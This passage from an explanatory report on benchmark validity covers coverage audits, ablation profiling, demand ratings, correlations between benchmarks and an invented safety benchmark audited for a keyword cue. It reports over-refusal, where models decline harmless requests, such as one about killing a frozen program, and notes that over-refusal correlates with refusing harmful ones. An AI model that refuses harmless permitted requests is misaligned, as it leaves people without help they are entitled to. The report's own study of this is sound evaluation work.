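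### A before-and-after test of a rebuilt benchmark

None of the audits and training studies described so far added items to a benchmark for its missing features and then measured whether the test had improved. Song and colleagues shortened their telecom test, but they measured only how closely it reproduced the original scores. An experiment on added items would need several versions of the same benchmark:

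| Version | Added items |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | 300 items written for features that the audit found missing |
| C | 300 items written from a description of the construct, without the audit |
| D | 300 real requests on the subject, chosen at random |

Version C is the most important comparison because adding 300 items usually makes a score more precise, and careful writers may fill the gaps without an SAE. The writers for B and C should have similar expertise and equal time, and reviewers who don't know which version an item comes from should check every answer. The researchers should fix the audit's settings and the rules for judging success before they see any scores. They could then test about 40 models from several developers, including some released after the writers finished.

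To compare the failures found, experts would examine the wrong answers on the added items, exclude faulty questions, and count the distinct weaknesses they can confirm. Counting all wrong answers would favor versions with confusing items.

To compare reliability, the researchers would split each version into random halves and correlate the models' scores on them. If the halves correlate at $r$, the estimated reliability of the full version is

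$$r_{\mathrm{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

A correlation of 0.80 gives a reliability of 0.89. Adding unfamiliar subjects can lower reliability even when it makes the test more representative, because a model's results on one subject may not match its results on another. Researchers should also compare the versions of the test at equal length.

To compare how well the versions predict performance in real use, experts would grade every model's responses to a new sample of real requests, separate from those in version D. The researchers would then check which version's scores best predict the grades. With only forty models, a correlation of 0.70 between a version's scores and the grades would have a 95% interval from about 0.50 to 0.83. Because every version uses the same models, estimates of the differences between versions would be more precise than this, but the researchers could still miss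 a small advantage.

If B does better than A but no better than C, the improvement came from writing more items rather than from the audit. If B exposes more failures but predicts the grades no better, it can help developers find faults, but its average score is not a better guide to real use.

A cheaper trial could extend the test in which auditors look for deleted subjects, and it wouldn't need experts to grade real requests. Researchers could delete 10 of MMLU's subjects and have two groups of writers, one with an SAE audit and one without, add items for whatever seems to be missing. They would then check which group's items better predict the models' scores on the deleted questions. Gaps made this way are probably easier to find than those a benchmark's makers left by accident.

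## What coverage evidence says about the ability being measured

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at Educational Testing Service, named two ways a test score can mislead. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the ability its makers claim to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to that ability. A driving test without parking underrepresents driving ability. A driving test with instructions in dense legal English has irrelevant variance, because some good drivers fail when they can't follow the instructions. Messick called this irrelevant difficulty. The opposite, irrelevant easiness, arises when people can pass by noticing clues in the test.

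Missing subjects are evidence that a benchmark underrepresents the ability it is meant to measure. So is heavy repetition of some subjects, which leaves the others with little effect on the score. A difference from deployment traffic counts as underrepresentation only if the benchmark's makers claim to measure performance in real use. Spurious cues make questions easier for reasons unrelated to the ability. A logic problem that becomes harder when the people in it have foreign names may be harder for an unrelated reason. According to *Unified validity and threats*, a chapter on test validity, an outline of what a test should contain can reveal both underrepresentation and these unrelated effects on difficulty.

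A cue can change how models rank if it helps some more than others, but if it helps them all equally, it only raises their scores. Suppose a cue in a four-option test raises a model's success on questions it can't answer from 25% to 39%. Model A knows 60% of the answers and uses the cue, so it scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.39, or 75.6%. Model B knows 65% and ignores the cue, so it scores 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.25, or 73.8%. Model A ranks higher although it knows fewer answers. If Model B also used the cue, it would score 78.7% and rank first. An auditor who finds a cue therefore has to run several models to learn whether it distorts comparisons between them.

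### From an active feature to an ability

*Qwen-Scope* interprets each active feature as a "micro-capability", and the set of features that a benchmark activates as a fingerprint of what it probes. That interpretation skips several steps. The full argument runs as follows:

1. The benchmark's items activate feature F.
2. F's label is right, so the items contain concept X.
3. Models use X to solve the items, and X is not merely present in the text.
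4. Ability A needs X.
5. The score depends on X, so a model that handles X badly scores lower.
6. The benchmark therefore measures A, or at least the part of A that involves X.

Each step can fail while the others hold. In the question about Gina's socks, the colour feature is labelled correctly and a solver uses colour to pick out the red pairs, but calculating percentages doesn't require colour. A WinoGrande sentence about a surgeon involves medicine, but the solver doesn't use medical knowledge. Scoring can also leave out something the ability requires. If a MATH problem asked for a justification, a model could omit it and still get full credit, because the grading program checks only the final answer.

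If an auditor were 90% sure of each of the four steps from the label to the score, and the doubts were independent, the chance that all four hold would be 66%.

Bohacek and colleagues list "Concept Activation Is Not Capability" among the limits of their method. Their warning concerns models, but it applies equally to benchmarks, since a test can activate a concept on every item without measuring it.

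To show that a benchmark leaves out part of an ability, an auditor only has to establish that the ability requires that part and that no item covers it. The auditor doesn't need to know how models solve the items or what moves the score, because no items cover the missing part. Coverage audits are therefore better at showing what a benchmark fails to measure than what it measures.

Reading the items and trying fresh texts can settle whether the label is right. The remaining steps need other kinds of evidence.

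### Disabling parts of a model

Ablation testing is one way to find out what a model uses, by disabling part of it and seeing which scores fall. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the term to Allen Newell, who took it from biology in 1975.

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, used ablation to break ten benchmarks down into ten abilities, such as deductive, quantitative and temporal reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 2,000 four-option questions for each ability. The researchers then estimated how much each of the tested model's parameters $\theta_j$ matters for those questions:

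$$I_j = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_j\right|$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on the questions, and $I_j$ approximates how much the error would change if the parameter were zero. They set the top 1.024% of parameters to zero, choosing only from the MLP layers, which process each token separately. They did this once for each ability, which gave ten damaged models, and ran all of them on the benchmarks. The Ability Impact Score is the share of the original model's advantage over guessing that the damage removes:

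$$\mathrm{AIS} = \frac{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{damaged}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

If a model gets 70% on a four-option test and the damaged version gets 61%, the score is 0.09/0.45, or 0.2.

For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, benchmarks often depended on abilities other than the ones their names suggest. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended most on temporal and commonsense reasoning and only modestly on deduction. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, depended most on knowledge recall and on understanding relations between things, and quantitative reasoning ranked in the middle. MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, depended on nearly all the abilities tested. Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities and that benchmarks with similar labels can draw on different ones.

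Their published accuracies give a reason for caution:

| Parameters set to zero | GSM8K | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 17.9% |
| Those for recalling details from the text | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| Those for quantitative reasoning | 74.2% | 13.6% |

The impact score for quantitative reasoning is 0.04 for GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, and 0.24 for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The score for Natural Questions is probably higher because the damage also removed some knowledge, or because the model's weak performance on that benchmark is easily disturbed. Factual questions are unlikely to depend six times as heavily on quantitative reasoning as arithmetic problems do.

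Ten experts checked the diagnostic questions and chose the intended ability for 92.2% of them; the lowest rate for any ability was 74%. This suggests that the questions test the intended abilities, but it can't show that the chosen parameters serve only one ability. All 20,000 questions are multiple choice, so each set of parameters may include some that help with the format. Zeroing parameters that matter just as much for an unrelated set of questions would show how much any damage of this size lowers the score on each benchmark.

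The researchers also compared the profiles of three models on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The average similarity was 0.64, and every value was above their reference line of 0.5. But by their formula, two unrelated profiles of ten evenly spread random values would score around 0.85, so scores above 0.5 are not evidence that the models agree.

Benchmark scores also differ in how much they fall when a model is damaged. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed whole groups of components from two models. GSM8K scores fell to 0% in nearly every case. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by less than 6% in most cases and rose by 4.1% in one. A long calculation fails if any step fails, so almost any serious damage to a model will make a mathematics benchmark look dependent on the removed components.

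Ablation provides evidence that a coverage audit doesn't, because it changes what the model can do and measures the result. This evidence applies only to the model tested, since another model may solve the same items differently.

### What the ability needs

Whether an ability requires a concept depends on how the benchmark's makers define the ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often they define it at all. The researchers searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. Then 29 experts recorded how each paper defined, sampled and scored what it measured.

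| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, often because the thing being measured, such as harmlessness, can be defined in many ways. Only about 41% of the papers had a definition that the reviewers considered widely agreed on. For the other papers, two auditors given the same list of missing features could reasonably disagree about which ones matter.

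The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captures users' intentions better. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, their average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means they gave the same answer about 76% of the time.

One of their examples shows a gap that a feature profile would probably miss. Students take the AIME exam without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A high score therefore doesn't predict how well a model handles large numbers. Features for arithmetic and equations would presumably activate whether or not the numbers were convenient.

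#### Rating what each item demands

Another approach is to read each item and judge which abilities it requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, wrote 18 rubrics covering abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and sources of difficulty such as the length of the task. Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks.

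To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of items and then agreed on a level for each. On an index where 1 means exact agreement and 0.7 is generally regarded as good, agreement averaged 0.83 among the five people and 0.86 between their agreed levels and GPT-4o's. Agreement is easier to reach on abilities that few items need. In an earlier version of the study, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), most benchmarks had level 0 for spatial reasoning and for understanding other people's minds.

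Zhou and colleagues say that a benchmark lacks sensitivity if it doesn't contain items at every level of the ability it is meant to measure, and lacks specificity if it also requires other abilities. They correspond closely to underrepresentation and irrelevant variance, and many of the 20 benchmarks had at least one of these faults.

The levels explain results that would otherwise look contradictory. A version of Qwen 14B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model took four tests whose makers associate them with reasoning:

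| Benchmark | Accuracy | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Low: typically level 2 for quantitative and level 1 for logical reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Higher reasoning demands than GPQA |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more knowledge of natural and applied science |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Around level 4, and sometimes 5, for reasoning |

GPQA consists of difficult science questions, so part of the model's trouble there came from missing knowledge, not weak reasoning. A coverage audit might also find the scientific content, but it could easily miss the difference in difficulty between GSM8K and OlymMATH Hard, since a feature for quantities can be active on both easy and hard problems. A benchmark can underrepresent an ability by testing it only at its easiest level.

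The ratings also predict which items a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor for each model on the demand levels. On new tasks and benchmarks, these predictors did better than ones based on embeddings or fine-tuned language models. The comparison didn't include SAE features, but it is good evidence that the ratings capture something that affects scores. *Scales++* (2025) uses GPT-4o's ratings on 16 of the dimensions to choose small subsets of benchmarks.

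A rating describes the ability needed to solve an item properly. If a wrong option is absurd or the model has memorised the answer, the model may not need that ability. The rubrics partly account for this with a scale for how unusual the item is and a separate estimate of how easy the answer is to guess.

### What the scores move with

Models' scores on two benchmarks should agree if the benchmarks measure the same ability, and agree less if they measure different abilities. Psychologists call these properties convergent and discriminant validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested both with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They dropped benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, which left 48. They then grouped the benchmarks by what their makers say they measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, and correlated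 the model rankings.

Capability benchmarks mostly ranked models similarly. Rankings from reasoning benchmarks correlated about as well with those from knowledge benchmarks as with those from other reasoning benchmarks, so the scores give little evidence that reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities. Safety benchmarks in the same group often ranked models differently, and many correlations within the refusal, safety detection and bias groups were near zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't conclude from this that the benchmarks are badly made, because safety may consist of several properties that aren't necessarily correlated.

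They found similar patterns in answers to individual items. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one item response model with a single ability and another with a separate ability for each benchmark, then used both to predict held-out answers. Separate abilities improved the AUC by 0.012 for capability benchmarks in the same group and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks in the same group. The largest improvement, 0.062, was between refusal and over-refusal (declining harmless requests). Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too, so a benchmark that contains only harmful requests doesn't measure whether a model answers harmless ones, which most people also want.

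Benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal also agreed more with each other if they had the same format, such as multiple choice or free responses graded by a language model. In a regression that included both, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks with a language-model grader and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept effect disappeared. The format effect looks like irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that don't come from the ability being measured. However, if most refusal benchmarks in the sample use a language-model grader and most reasoning benchmarks don't, the regression can't fully separate format from concept.

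#### When the features fit and the scores don't

BBQ, one of the bias tests in the Competency Gaps suite, shows why an auditor needs this kind of evidence. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. An SAE would probably find features for gender and stereotypes in such items. A test of social bias clearly needs both, so by that standard BBQ covers its subject.

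Accuracy scores on BBQ, a bias benchmark, follow reasoning more closely than bias. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's average correlation, ignoring signs, was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A model may answer a BBQ question wrongly because it is biased or because it reads carelessly, and the accuracy score doesn't separate the two. DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias test, correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.14. In contrast, OR-Bench, which tests over-refusal, correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any capability group, by 0.52 to 0.62.

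The BBQ result probably reflects general ability more than reasoning in particular. Desai and colleagues didn't remove the tendency of strong models to do well at everything, and the other bias benchmarks agree so poorly with one another that almost any consistent group of benchmarks could be closer to BBQ. The result still matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. They could also report BBQ's separate bias score.

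This kind of check needs many models, and the study took about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors. But Desai and colleagues released all the scores, so the makers of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and see which existing benchmarks it resembles.

### One safety benchmark, sentence by sentence

In an invented example, a benchmark called Gatekeeper has 400 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones. Its score averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers. Its makers report scores of 94% for model M and 90% for model N.

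Before looking at any features, an auditor lists eight kinds of harmful request that such a test should include. Using feature profiles, keyword searches and reading, the auditor finds five of them, but no threats, stalking or blackmail. Features for violence and crime are active on most of the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones. A rule that refuses any request containing a word from a short list of alarming words scores 93.5%, refusing 92% of the harmful requests and answering 95% of the harmless ones.

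To test the cue, the auditor writes 50 harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "How do I kill a frozen computer program?", and 50 harmful requests in mild language. Model M answers 20 of the harmless requests and refuses 35 of the harmful ones, for a score of 55%.

| Sentence in Gatekeeper's report | Effect of the audit |
|---|---|
| "The harmful requests cover weapons, drugs, fraud, hacking and self-harm." | Supports it |
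| "Gatekeeper covers the main kinds of harmful request." | Weakens it |
| "A high score shows that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones." | Weakens it |
| "Model M scored 94% and model N scored 90%." | Leaves it untouched |
| "People agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of responses." | Leaves it untouched |
| "Models with higher scores give fewer harmful responses in real use." | Leaves it untouched |

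The audit supports the sentence about the five subjects because that sentence describes the content of the items, which the auditor read. The sentence about the main kinds of harm fails because the items underrepresent some of them, provided the makers accept the auditor's list of harms. If they had defined harm as help with serious crimes against strangers, they could argue that stalking is outside their scope.

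The sentence about telling requests apart has a problem of irrelevant easiness, because a model could score well without that ability by using the word rule. M's results on the new requests show that it depends at least partly on the wording. The auditor should run N on them too, because M's results don't show whether N also depends on the wording. If N scored 80%, the makers would have good reason to doubt that M is better at recognising harm, even though M did score higher on the original benchmark.

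The agreement between people and the grader is about the responses, which the auditor never examined. The claim about real use could still be true despite the gaps and the cue, for example if most harmful requests in practice are openly worded. Testing it would require scores for several models and data on how often each one gives harmful responses to real users.

The makers could publish a narrower claim without writing new items: "Model M refuses most openly worded requests for help with weapons, drugs, fraud, hacking and self-harm, and answers most harmless requests that contain no alarming words."
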